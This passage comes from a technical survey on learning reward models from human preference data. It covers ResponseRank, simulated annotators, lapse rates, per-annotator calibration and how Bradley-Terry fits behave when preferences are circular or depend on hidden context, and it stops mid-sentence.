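An annotator who gives only a binary answer may still reveal how strong her preference is, for instance by answering quickly. *ResponseRank* uses such signals without assuming a formula relating them to rewards. It groups comparisons so that the signal should be reliable within each group, for example by annotator, and ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest preference to weakest. The reward model then learns to reproduce these rankings.

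The training loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, with the reward differences themselves as the items. A fixed item with a value of 0 goes at the end of each ranking, so that every preferred answer must also have the higher reward. Suppose a group contains two comparisons, and the annotator answered the first one faster. If the reward differences are 1.7 and 0.5, the probability of the observed ranking is

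exp(1.7)/(exp(1.7) + exp(0.5) + 1) × exp(0.5)/(exp(0.5) + 1) ≈ 0.674 × 0.622 ≈ 0.42

If the reward differences were the other way round, the probability would be 0.17. For a group with a single comparison, the probability is exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1) = σ(s), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The method uses only the order of the signals, so it is consistent with Stevens's warning about ordinal scales. Grouping by annotator also handles differences between cautious and bold annotators, because each annotator's stronger label still indicates a stronger preference than her weaker one.

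In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers in which four of 227 annotators judged each pair. They compared three signals of preference strength, with 30 training runs each, and measured accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Response time worked poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications and fill in other fields. Annotators' own ratings of each preference as slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and let ResponseRank match the final Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs.

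Some of the benefit on MultiPref's own test pairs came from the ranking loss rather than the signals, since even training on random rankings gave better results there than the standard Bradley-Terry model. But random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2.

Graded labels may still be useful despite the weak result for stated strength. MultiPref has only two strengths, and comparisons with the same stated strength can't be ranked against each other. Agreement between annotators may also suit a reward model better because it estimates the probability of a choice, which a Bradley-Terry reward difference represents. But measuring agreement requires several annotators for every pair, whereas one annotator can supply a label such as "slightly better".

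## Simulating annotators

Researchers who fit a reward model to human judgements can't measure how far off it is, because the true reward behind a person's preferences is unknown. If they simulate the judgements instead, they can choose a reward function, write a program that answers comparisons according to it, fit a reward model to the answers, and compare that model with the original function. The program also costs very little per answer and answers in the same way for every method under test. But the results apply to people only to the extent that the program answers as people do.

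### A perfect annotator

Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments both with people and with an *oracle*, a program that has access to the task's real reward. Given two clips, the oracle always picks the one with the higher total reward. If the totals are the same, as often happens in Atari games when the player scores nothing in either clip, it labels the clips as equal.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 answers from the oracle trained the system almost as well as the real reward did, and 1,400 trained it slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes it easier to learn from. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Atari games, 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 from the oracle.

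On two tasks, human feedback worked better than the oracle's. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which a robot called Ant was standing upright, and this helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, while the game's own score gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from. So the human annotators were applying a somewhat different reward, not just the oracle's reward with noise added. Most of these comparisons are rough, since each human result came from a single training run.

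An oracle is also an odd annotator for the Bradley-Terry model, which infers the size of a reward difference from how inconsistent the answers are. The oracle always prefers the better clip, however small or large the difference, so asking it the same question again adds no information.

### Answers given at random

The oracle made no mistakes, but the reward model that Christiano and colleagues fitted allowed for some. It assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, however clear the comparison. This share is the *lapse rate*, written λ here, and it changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

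P(first preferred) = (1 − λ) × σ(s) + λ/2

At s = 4 the ordinary model gives a probability of 98.2%. With λ = 0.1 the probability is 0.9 × 0.982 + 0.05, or about 93%. It can't exceed 95% however large s becomes, because half of the random answers go to the worse clip.

The correction matters most when an annotator gives a surprising answer. Suppose the reward model puts the first clip ahead by 4 and the annotator picks the second. The ordinary loss pulls the two rewards together at a rate of 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Including the lapse rate reduces the pull to 0.24, or to less than 0.001 for a lead of 10. Under the model, such an answer is probably a slip, so a few careless clicks on obvious pairs have little effect on the scale.

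Later papers sometimes describe the 10% differently. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, report that Christiano and colleagues switched 10% of the simulated labels. But Christiano and colleagues used the 10% in the fitted model, not in the oracle, as the rate of answering at random. A random choice between two options is right half the time, so reversing 10% of answers caps agreement at 90% and is equivalent to a lapse rate of 20%.

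Whether a 10% lapse rate is realistic depends on the annotators and the task. In the kidney study, people gave their usual answer to the easy pair 99% of the time, which would fit a rate of about 2%.

### Teachers with one fault at a time

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaced the oracle with simulated "teachers", each with a different fault. Every teacher runs the same program. It first discards the question if neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold. If the two totals are closer than a second threshold, it answers "equal". Otherwise it draws a winner from the Bradley-Terry model with rationality parameter β, then reverses the answer with probability ε. The researchers gave each teacher its fault by changing one setting and leaving the others at their perfect values.

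| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite | Always picks the better clip |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Errs on 10% of all pairs, close or not |
| Skipping | First threshold above 0 | Declines to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | Second threshold above 0 | Declares close pairs equal |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

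The thresholds rise as the system improves. Each threshold is a tenth of the points the system currently averages over the length of a clip. If the system earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 points over a 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2.5 points.

The short-sighted teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. This teacher is perfectly consistent, so collecting more of its answers wouldn't correct the error.

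Because β can't be separated from the size of the rewards, β = 1 makes a teacher more erratic on some tasks than on others. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids this by rescaling the reward until the average preference probability is 0.9.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO (an updated version of Christiano's method), on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, the skipping teacher and the equal teacher, which always answer correctly, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. The stochastic teacher follows exactly the model that both algorithms assume, so its poor results must come from the noise and not from misspecification. The researchers do not discuss the results for the short-sighted teacher.

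On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. That may be partly an artefact of the simulation. The program compares the exact totals of two clips to decide whether they are equal, so every "equal" correctly indicates that the difference is below the threshold. Under the Rao-Kupper model, by contrast, a tie depends on a noisy impression, so some ties are between clips that really differ.

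Lee and colleagues also tried to protect PEBBLE against the mistaken teacher with soft labels of 0.95 and 0.05, citing Christiano and colleagues as a precedent, but this barely helped. Soft labels are not equivalent to a lapse rate. When the annotator picks a clip that trails by 4, soft labels reduce the pull only from 0.98 to 0.93, whereas the lapse rate reduces it to 0.24. The test, on one task with 500 questions, therefore provides little evidence about whether Christiano's correction would have worked.

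### Ratings, corrections and descriptions

Metz and colleagues extended the oracle to six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, and corrections of a clip. To rate a clip, their program divides the range of total rewards into ten equal intervals and reports which one the clip falls in. This is a cut-point model for single items, with equally spaced cut-points and no noise. For comparisons, the program leaves out pairs that differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation, which removes the hardest comparisons.

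They then added noise to the underlying rewards instead of reversing labels at random, so most of the errors fell on close pairs. Ratings and comparisons became less accurate as the noise grew. "Descriptive" feedback, in which the program groups similar situations and reports each group's average reward, was less affected by the noise and gave the best results overall. The simulation partly builds in this advantage, because averaging removes detail that the learner would otherwise have to work out, and because no person could state the average reward of a cluster of robot positions as a number. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is a simple assumption and recommend fitting it to measurements of people.

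### Language models as annotators

For a robot task, researchers can build an oracle from the task's real reward. A chatbot's answer has no such reward, so they often ask a language model to act as the annotator. They can then check its judgements against human ones.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (*AlpacaFarm*, 2023) created 13 simulated annotators by giving several commercial language models different prompts. They reversed 25% of the answers at random when producing training data. A thousand comparisons cost about $6, compared with $300 for human annotators. Before the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, while a fourth person agreed with it 66% of the time.

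A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well, but it was a worse simulator. If a chatbot trains for too long on a learned reward, people start to like its answers less even though the predicted reward keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*. Dubois and colleagues saw it with human labels and with their noisy pool of 13, but not with GPT-4 alone, so a researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have concluded that training could safely go on much longer. The team measured variability by how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others from the same source. This happened 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool, 26% for the pool without reversals and 10% for GPT-4.

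Reversing a quarter of the choices produces roughly the right amount of disagreement, but on the wrong pairs. It caps every preference at 75%, even when one of the two answers is gibberish. It also compresses the reward scale. If annotators prefer an answer 90% of the time, the reversals lower this to 70%, and the Bradley-Terry reward difference falls from 2.20 to 0.85. The ranking of the answers stays the same, as Dubois and colleagues point out. A lower β would also produce disagreement, but mostly on close pairs, where people also disagree.

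The main test was whether the simulation ranked training methods as people would. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across 11 systems, and 0.94 across only those that Dubois and colleagues had trained themselves. Both correlations are high, but some of the systems differed so much in quality that almost any sensible annotator would have ranked them correctly.

The realistic noise made the simulated labels worse for training a chatbot for actual use. People preferred the best chatbot trained on the noisy labels to a fixed rival 43% of the time, about the same as before this training (44%). The figure was 50% for a chatbot trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels and 55% for one trained on human labels.

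More recent work confirms that noise and preferences need to be checked separately. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted a preference function to each kind of evaluator and measured the error that no such function could remove. This error was 1.25 for people, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.32 for GPT-4o. The human figure includes disagreements between individuals, so one would expect it to be the highest. Choosing a substitute for people by noise alone would favour Llama, even though its fitted preferences were much further from the human ones, at a distance of 5.16 compared with 0.97 for GPT-4o.

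Language models' choices can also be spread more evenly over the options than people's choices. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated and real choices in 78 design tasks and found that this was usually the case. The most popular option was the same in only 53% of the tasks. In a few tasks, however, people were evenly divided while the language model gave the same answer every time. Raising or lowering the noise by the same amount in every task would not fix both kinds of error.

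*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes a market research method that closely resembles the Luce-Shepard response model. A language model plays a consumer and writes a short comment on a product. A second model converts the comment and five reference statements, one for each point on a five-point scale, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The probability of each rating is proportional to the similarity between the comment and that rating's statement. The reference statements serve as anchors, and every rating has the same response bias.

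### A recipe for a graded annotator

None of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* can answer "slightly better". The following steps produce such answers.

1. Choose a reward for every item. It may come from a formula, a game's score or a published reward model.
2. Put the two items in random order and compute s, the reward of the first minus the reward of the second.
3. Multiply s by the annotator's β. If she favours whichever item comes first, add a constant.
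4. Convert the result into a probability for each label, using either the cut-point model or the Luce-Shepard model.
5. Add lapses. With K labels, multiply each probability by 1 − λ and add λ/K. Then draw a label.
6. Repeat for other annotators, giving each one her own β, lapse rate, and cut-points or biases.

Suppose the first item has a reward of 1.9 and the second 1.1, so s = 0.8. Two annotators judge the pair. The strict one uses strong words only for large differences, and the lenient one uses them freely. In the cut-point model, both have β = 2, but the strict annotator has cut-points at ±1 and ±2.5 and the lenient one at ±0.4 and ±1.2. The strict annotator answers "much better" with probability σ(1.6 − 2.5) = σ(−0.9), or 28.9%. With a lapse rate of 5%, this becomes 0.95 × 28.9% + 1%, or 28.5%.

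In the Luce-Shepard version, the anchors are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and similarity is Gaussian. The bias towards each "much" label is 0.5 for the strict annotator and 3 for the lenient one, and the other labels have a bias of 1. Here β is 1 because a unit of reward represents a stronger preference in this model. Every figure in the table includes lapses.

| Annotator and model | Much worse | Slightly worse | About the same | Slightly better | Much better |
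|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, cut-points | 2.5% | 6.0% | 28.1% | 34.9% | 28.5% |
| Lenient, cut-points | 6.4% | 6.9% | 11.7% | 17.1% | 57.9% |
| Strict, Luce-Shepard | 1.4% | 9.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% | 11.7% |
| Lenient, Luce-Shepard | 2.7% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 28.2% | 41.5% |

To draw a label, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and adds up the probabilities from left to right until the total passes that number. If the number is 0.50, the strict annotator in the first row answers "slightly better" and the lenient one in the second row answers "much better".

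Step 5 spreads lapses evenly over the labels, but someone who clicks without reading may press the same button every time. Such an annotator's lapses should go to her favourite label. In step 6, it matters whether the annotators' errors are independent, because pooling many annotators tends to cancel independent errors but not shared ones. *AltRA-Test* (2026) gives every simulated annotator a personal bias towards certain labels, and in other runs makes several annotators err towards the same wrong label.

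*ABC-Align* (2026) adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the reward difference and describes about 30% of pairs as ambiguous as a result. But the reward differences in that simulation typically have a standard deviation of about 6. The noise therefore reverses only about 2.5% of the labels, so the simulated annotators are much more reliable than the description suggests.

### Estimating the settings from real labels

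Lapses are easiest to measure on pairs with an obvious answer. If annotators get 6 of 200 such pairs wrong, the error rate is 3%. With two labels, an annotator who lapses still picks the right one half the time by chance, so the lapse rate is about 6%, give or take roughly 5 percentage points.

Asking an annotator the same question twice gives information about β. If the annotator picks A with probability p each time, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 82% corresponds to p = 0.9, which means that β times the reward difference is 2.20. Annotators who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

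Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for five-point scales: two answers one point apart count as consistent, two points apart as marginal, and three or more as inconsistent. They prefer to set the limits by how much attentive annotators vary on the same task. The recipe illustrates why, since the strict annotator in the first row of the table would give two answers within one label of each other only 72% of the time, and the lenient one 65%, although their preferences never change. A simulation should reproduce the rate found when real annotators answer the same question twice.

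We estimate cut-points and biases by maximum likelihood, as in the earlier sections, but separately for each annotator. From an annotator's full set of answers, we can distinguish low cut-points from a high β, just as we can distinguish caution from a weak preference. The annotators must also judge some of the same items. Otherwise, we can't tell whether an annotator who gives low ratings is strict or happened to get worse items.

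Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had plenty of overlap, including 70 social media comments that more than 200 people each had rated for signs of hate speech. They used an adjacent-category logit model in which the log-odds of each label against the one below are

comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − label's threshold

A "severe" rater here needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher label by e. If the same rater compared two comments, severity would cancel, because it lowers both ratings equally. The strictness in the recipe is different: it is how far apart two items must be before the rater uses a strong word.

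They then placed language models on the human scale. The models differed from people in severity, and across 33 models the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52). In a separate fit to nine models' ratings, the thresholds for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, so some middle labels were not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. A simulator with evenly spaced cut-points would not reproduce these disordered thresholds. The language models still agreed well with one another on the violence question, so agreement between raters does not prove that the scale works.

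A single number for each person's strictness may not be enough either. *VetScore* (2026) estimated how rating thresholds, like those on a five-point scale, differ between people who judged how harmful claims about animal health could be.

 The annotators were similar in their overall sensitivity to harm, but their thresholds differed substantially.

Many annotators supply too few labels for a reliable estimate of their own. The standard remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes each person's estimate with the group average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives the personal estimate a weight of

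τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. Suppose τ² is 0.04, the group average is 1 and someone's own estimate is 1.8. If she has given six ratings and V is 0.12, the weight is 0.25 and the combined estimate is 1.2. With 60 ratings, V falls to 0.012, the weight rises to 0.77 and the estimate to about 1.6. In a simulation, the program can draw each annotator's settings from a distribution with the group's average and a variance of τ². Drawing from the raw personal estimates would exaggerate the differences between people, because those estimates also contain sampling error.

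### Pooling strict and lenient annotators

When strict annotators judge one chatbot and lenient annotators judge another, the difference in strictness can look like a difference in quality between the chatbots. In the recipe's cut-point example, with labels scored from −2 to 2, the strict annotator gives the pair an average of 0.81 and the lenient one 1.13.

Raj measured such differences in PRISM, a data set in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. He predicted the scores of 1,394 people from a shared reward model, using a straight line to convert rewards into scores. With one line for everybody, the typical error was 25.5 points. A separate line for each person reduced it to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.3. Most of the gain came from people's different starting levels, and this part of the gain remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards. Accuracy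 on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because a rising straight line never changes which of two answers scores higher.

Averaging can also waste information. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 people to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. They compared a neural network that could learn each person's habits with a simple average adjusted towards a typical distribution. On a five-point version of the scale, the network needed only ten people to predict as well as the average did with 18, but with two labels it needed 17.

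Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the average ignores. To predict how many people will answer 2 or lower, the average uses only whether each known answer is 2 or lower. The network can also learn that when a habitually harsh person answers 2, others will probably answer higher. The method requires the same identifiable people to answer many questions, and training the network requires extra answers. For predicting preferences as a reward model does, the saving on a five-point scale was 29%, and the researchers estimate that about 20% would remain in a large project after accounting for the extra answers.

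A single annotator's scale can also change from one question to the next. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, had a language model compare documents found by a search engine and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each search. To put all the searches on one scale, they then asked the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answers the query. They had to stretch the Bradley-Terry scores by a factor that varied about threefold between searches. The adjustment raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. A simulation with one β for all questions would omit this variation.

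### Fitting a different model from the one that generated the data

If researchers draw labels from the cut-point model and then fit the same model to them, its assumptions are true by construction. Good results show that the method can recover the rewards when those assumptions hold, which is useful for checking the code and the amount of data required, but they are not evidence that the assumptions hold for human annotators. Christiano and colleagues mention an early example, a 2012 study by Wilson and others that drew its "synthetic" feedback from the same Bayesian model it used to infer the reward.

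The problem affects comparisons between methods most. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) simulates normally distributed impressions with a different spread for each answer. It finds that its own model, which estimates these spreads, does better overall than Bradley-Terry, which assumes equal noise. Because the simulated data violated that assumption, the test was very unlikely to favour Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues' experiment with generated labels had a similar limitation.

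A fairer test uses each model both to generate labels and to fit them. The researcher fixes the rewards and generates one set of labels from cut-points and another from the Luce-Shepard model, estimating the settings of both from the same real annotators so that the label frequencies are similar. She then fits both models to both sets. Each model should do better on the labels it generated, so the informative results are the two in which the fitted model did not generate the labels. Because the models use different units, the score should not depend on the unit. Two such scores are the correlation between the true and estimated rankings, and the true reward of the answer that each fitted model picks as the best of many.

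Some mismatches between the model that generates the labels and the model fitted to them are harmless. Suppose a researcher collects unlimited data on a five-label scale, keeps only which side won, and fits Bradley-Terry. If the labels come from cut-points at ±0.5 and ±1.5, true differences of 1 and 2 produce estimates of 1.23 and 2.38. If they come from the Luce-Shepard model with anchors from −2 to 2 and equal bias, the estimates are 2.40 and 4.94. In both cases, doubling the true difference doubles the estimate to within about 3%. Switching between these two label models is therefore an easy test for a binary reward model. A harder test has to violate an assumption that both label models share.

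*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) simulates annotators whose choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model by an adjustable amount. Its simulator computes the usual reward difference and adds a circular preference, multiplied by a number γ that runs from 0 to 4. At γ = 0 the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose three chatbots are equally good, and the circular term adds γ to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Each then beats the next 73% of the time at γ = 1 and 98% of the time at γ = 4, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to balanced data predicts 50% for every pair at both settings. Running every method at each value of γ shows how quickly its errors grow as the data depart from the Bradley-Terry model. The same approach works for other simulation settings, such as the lapse rate, the advantage of coming first, or the gap between strict and lenient annotators.

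## What the learned reward means when annotators depart from the model

When annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward difference between two items is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. When they don't, the fitting procedure still assigns every item a reward, and the system still trains on it, but the reward's meaning depends on how the annotators departed from the model.

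### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 75%. The log-odds are 1.10 for every pair, so they add up to 3.30 around the circle. No rewards can match this, because reward differences around a circle always cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

This is the condition in Hamerle and Tutz's theorem, that log-odds add up along chains of items, applied to a circle.

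A group's preferences can be circular even when no member's are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox. If three annotators rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. That paper assumes that no individual has circular preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) allows for individuals with circular preferences when different attributes dominate different comparisons. An annotator might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its clarity and C over A for its brevity.

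*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, whether or not annotators follow the model, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss makes the model's probabilities as close as possible to the annotators' probabilities, on average over the compared pairs. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse one set of probabilities predicts an outcome than the true set does. The average weights each pair by how often annotators compared it. If the model is correct, these weights make no difference once there is enough data, because the model can match every pair at once. If it is wrong, they can determine the ranking, as the circular example shows.

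| Comparisons | Fitted ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' actual choices | none | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| All pairs equally often | three-way tie | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A–B ten times as often as the others | A, C, B | 71% | 39% | 39% |
| B–C ten times as often as the others | B, A, C | 39% | 71% | 39% |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, so whoever decides which pairs to show them also decides which item comes first.

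Pukdee and colleagues also describe a case in which the model fits exactly even though nobody has compared the answers. Suppose a developer builds training pairs by taking the "preferred" answer from a strong language model and, independently, the "rejected" one from a weak model. The Bradley-Terry model then holds, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. An answer that the strong model gives 4% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time has a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. A good fit to such data is therefore not evidence of how people choose.

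One way to handle circular preferences is to score pairs of answers instead of giving each answer its own reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that does this, the General Preference Model, whose only built-in constraint is that swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score. This allows circles, as when A, B and C sit at equal distances around a clock face and each beats the next one clockwise. Such a model can predict the 75% figures, but it doesn't identify a best answer, because there isn't one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions a way to train a system anyway, by treating the task as a game between two players. The aim is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In the example, that means giving A, B and C a third of the time each.

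### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Bradley-Terry can rank the wrong item first even when the preferences contain no cycles. In the following example, A beats both rivals, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry model | 46% | 69% | 71% |

The fitted model ranks B above A because it has to match each option's total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 125 times and A wins 115 times. The log-odds around the circle add up to 1.18 instead of zero, even though the majorities are consistent. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) also distinguishes circular log-odds from circular preferences. When a statistical test finds a circular component in the log-odds, the preferences are probably circular, but they may not be, because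 that component may be too weak to outweigh the consistent one.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) constructs a reversal of this kind and attributes it to limited attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the true reward difference multiplied by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. In the example, A may be much better than C in a way that is hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error in C, while C's faults are obvious next to B. A 60% preference can therefore come from answers that are close in quality, with a true difference of 0.41 and full attention, or from answers that are far apart, with a true difference of 4.1 and a tenth of the attention. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases. The second is more worrying for AI safety, because annotators may overlook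 the faults in a misleading answer.

Collecting more labels to make up for low attention is expensive, because the number needed to tell which of two answers is better scales with the inverse square of the attention factor. A tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. Better evaluation conditions, such as more time or help checking facts, would raise the attention factor itself.

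Xing's evidence is a circular component, larger than sampling noise, in human votes from Chatbot Arena. That rules out an exact Bradley-Terry model for those votes, but it doesn't show that attention is the cause. Pooling votes from people with different preferences can produce the same pattern, as the Condorcet paradox shows. Xing also presents the attention formula as an assumption motivated by economic theory, not a result derived from it.

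### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer A to B, and 40% strongly prefer B. If each annotator always picks the option she prefers, A wins 60% of comparisons and the fitted reward difference is log 1.5, or 0.41 in A's favour. The difference would be the same if both groups' preferences were mild, or if the majority's were strong and the minority's mild, because the binary labels record which option an annotator picked but not how strongly she preferred it.

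The consistency of people's choices partly reveals how strong their preferences are. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by a reward difference of 1, 40% prefer B by a difference of 10, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. The majority then picks A 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A wins 44% of comparisons overall, so B gets the higher learned reward. But if the majority's difference is 3, they pick A 95% of the time. A then wins 57% of comparisons and gets the higher learned reward, even though the average reward difference still favours B by 2.2. Choices can't become much more consistent than 95%, so they hardly distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

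Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the customer's income *hidden context* because it affects the judgement but isn't given to the reward model. They also prove that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

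If the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, and the noise is reasonably well behaved, the fitted rewards rank the options by their average utility. Thurstone's Case V meets this condition. The Pell Grant example does not meet it, because the benefit of the information varies much more between customers than the benefit of whatever replaces it.

### Bradley-Terry as a voting rule

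Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, the fitted rewards rank the options by their *Borda count*. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. For comparisons, an option's count is its average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. Under that assumption, options with more wins get higher rewards, because the fitted model reproduces each option's number of wins.

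A third option can therefore change the order of the first two. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the options A, B, C. The table shows the average win rates for two possible rankings by the other 40%.

| Ranking by the other 40% | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 80% | 70% | 0% | A |
| B, C, A | 60% | 70% | 20% | B |

In both rows, 60% of annotators prefer A to B. In the second row, B wins because the minority puts A last. The Borda count in effect measures how strongly an annotator prefers one option to another by how many options they rank between the two. Here this gives the minority's dislike of A some weight, but only because C is in the pool. In chatbot training, the pool contains whatever answers the developers generated, and it changes as the chatbot changes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail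 to pick an option that beats every other head to head, as it does with A in the second row.

The table also shows an incentive to lie. If the minority's true ranking is B, A, C, its members can make B win by claiming to prefer C to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this weakness of the Borda count. However, a single annotator among hundreds would have little influence and might not know how the developers use the answers.

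### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards, like the distribution over scores from 1 to 9 described earlier. They used a public data set in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. When the model was trained on both halves without labels to distinguish them, the answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in rewards, compared with 89% when it was trained on helpfulness alone and 77% on harmlessness alone. The lower share for the combined data means that more of the variation was attributed to hidden context.

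They then tested the reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one. The last two rows of the table give results for the version of their method that assigns a probability to each of several reward levels. The cautious variant scores an answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of the average.

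| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously, which penalises those that do badly on either criterion. Using the distribution's average did worse than the standard model. Caution suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but it is less clearly right for a conflict of tastes, where it would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

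A developer might prefer to identify the groups and give each its own rewards. Anonymous pairwise choices are not enough to do this. If every pair splits 50–50, half the annotators may rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or everyone may be choosing at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify hidden annotator types. In this example, such rankings would distinguish the two cases, because the two groups would produce only two of the six possible rankings. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of several Bradley-Terry models, one for each group, as "notoriously difficult to analyze". The problem is much easier when developers record who made each choice, as the kidney study's repeated questions showed.

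### Whether graded labels reveal strength

Graded labels seem to supply the strength of preference that binary labels leave out. Suppose the 60% who prefer A answer "A slightly better" and the 40% who prefer B answer "B much better". If we fit a cumulative logit model to the pooled answers, with cut-points at ±0.5 and ±1.5, the reward difference is 0.22 in B's favour. The binary labels give 0.41 in A's favour, so using the grades reverses the ranking.

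But the minority might use strong words more freely. The earlier sections showed how to distinguish a bold annotator from one with a strong preference by looking at her answers to many pairs. That method measures her preference relative to the randomness in her own answers, so it can't show how her strength of feeling compares with someone else's. If all of one person's rewards, cut-points and noise were multiplied by ten, every answer she gives would have the same probability as before, so we couldn't detect the change from any number of labels, graded or not.

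To add up preferences across people, a developer therefore has to choose a common unit. One convention is to assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy. Another is to rescale each person's preferences so that the distance from her worst option to her best is the same as everyone else's. These conventions can favour different options, and the choice between them is partly a question of fairness. Graded labels still show which of one person's preferences are stronger, but they also give a dishonest annotator a simpler way to gain influence, by calling everything "much better".

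### Judging decisions instead of totals

Even a single, consistent annotator may be judging something other than what the model assumes. When reward models learn from clips of behaviour, researchers usually assume that people compare the sums of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, which is how much worse the behaviour in the clip is than the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

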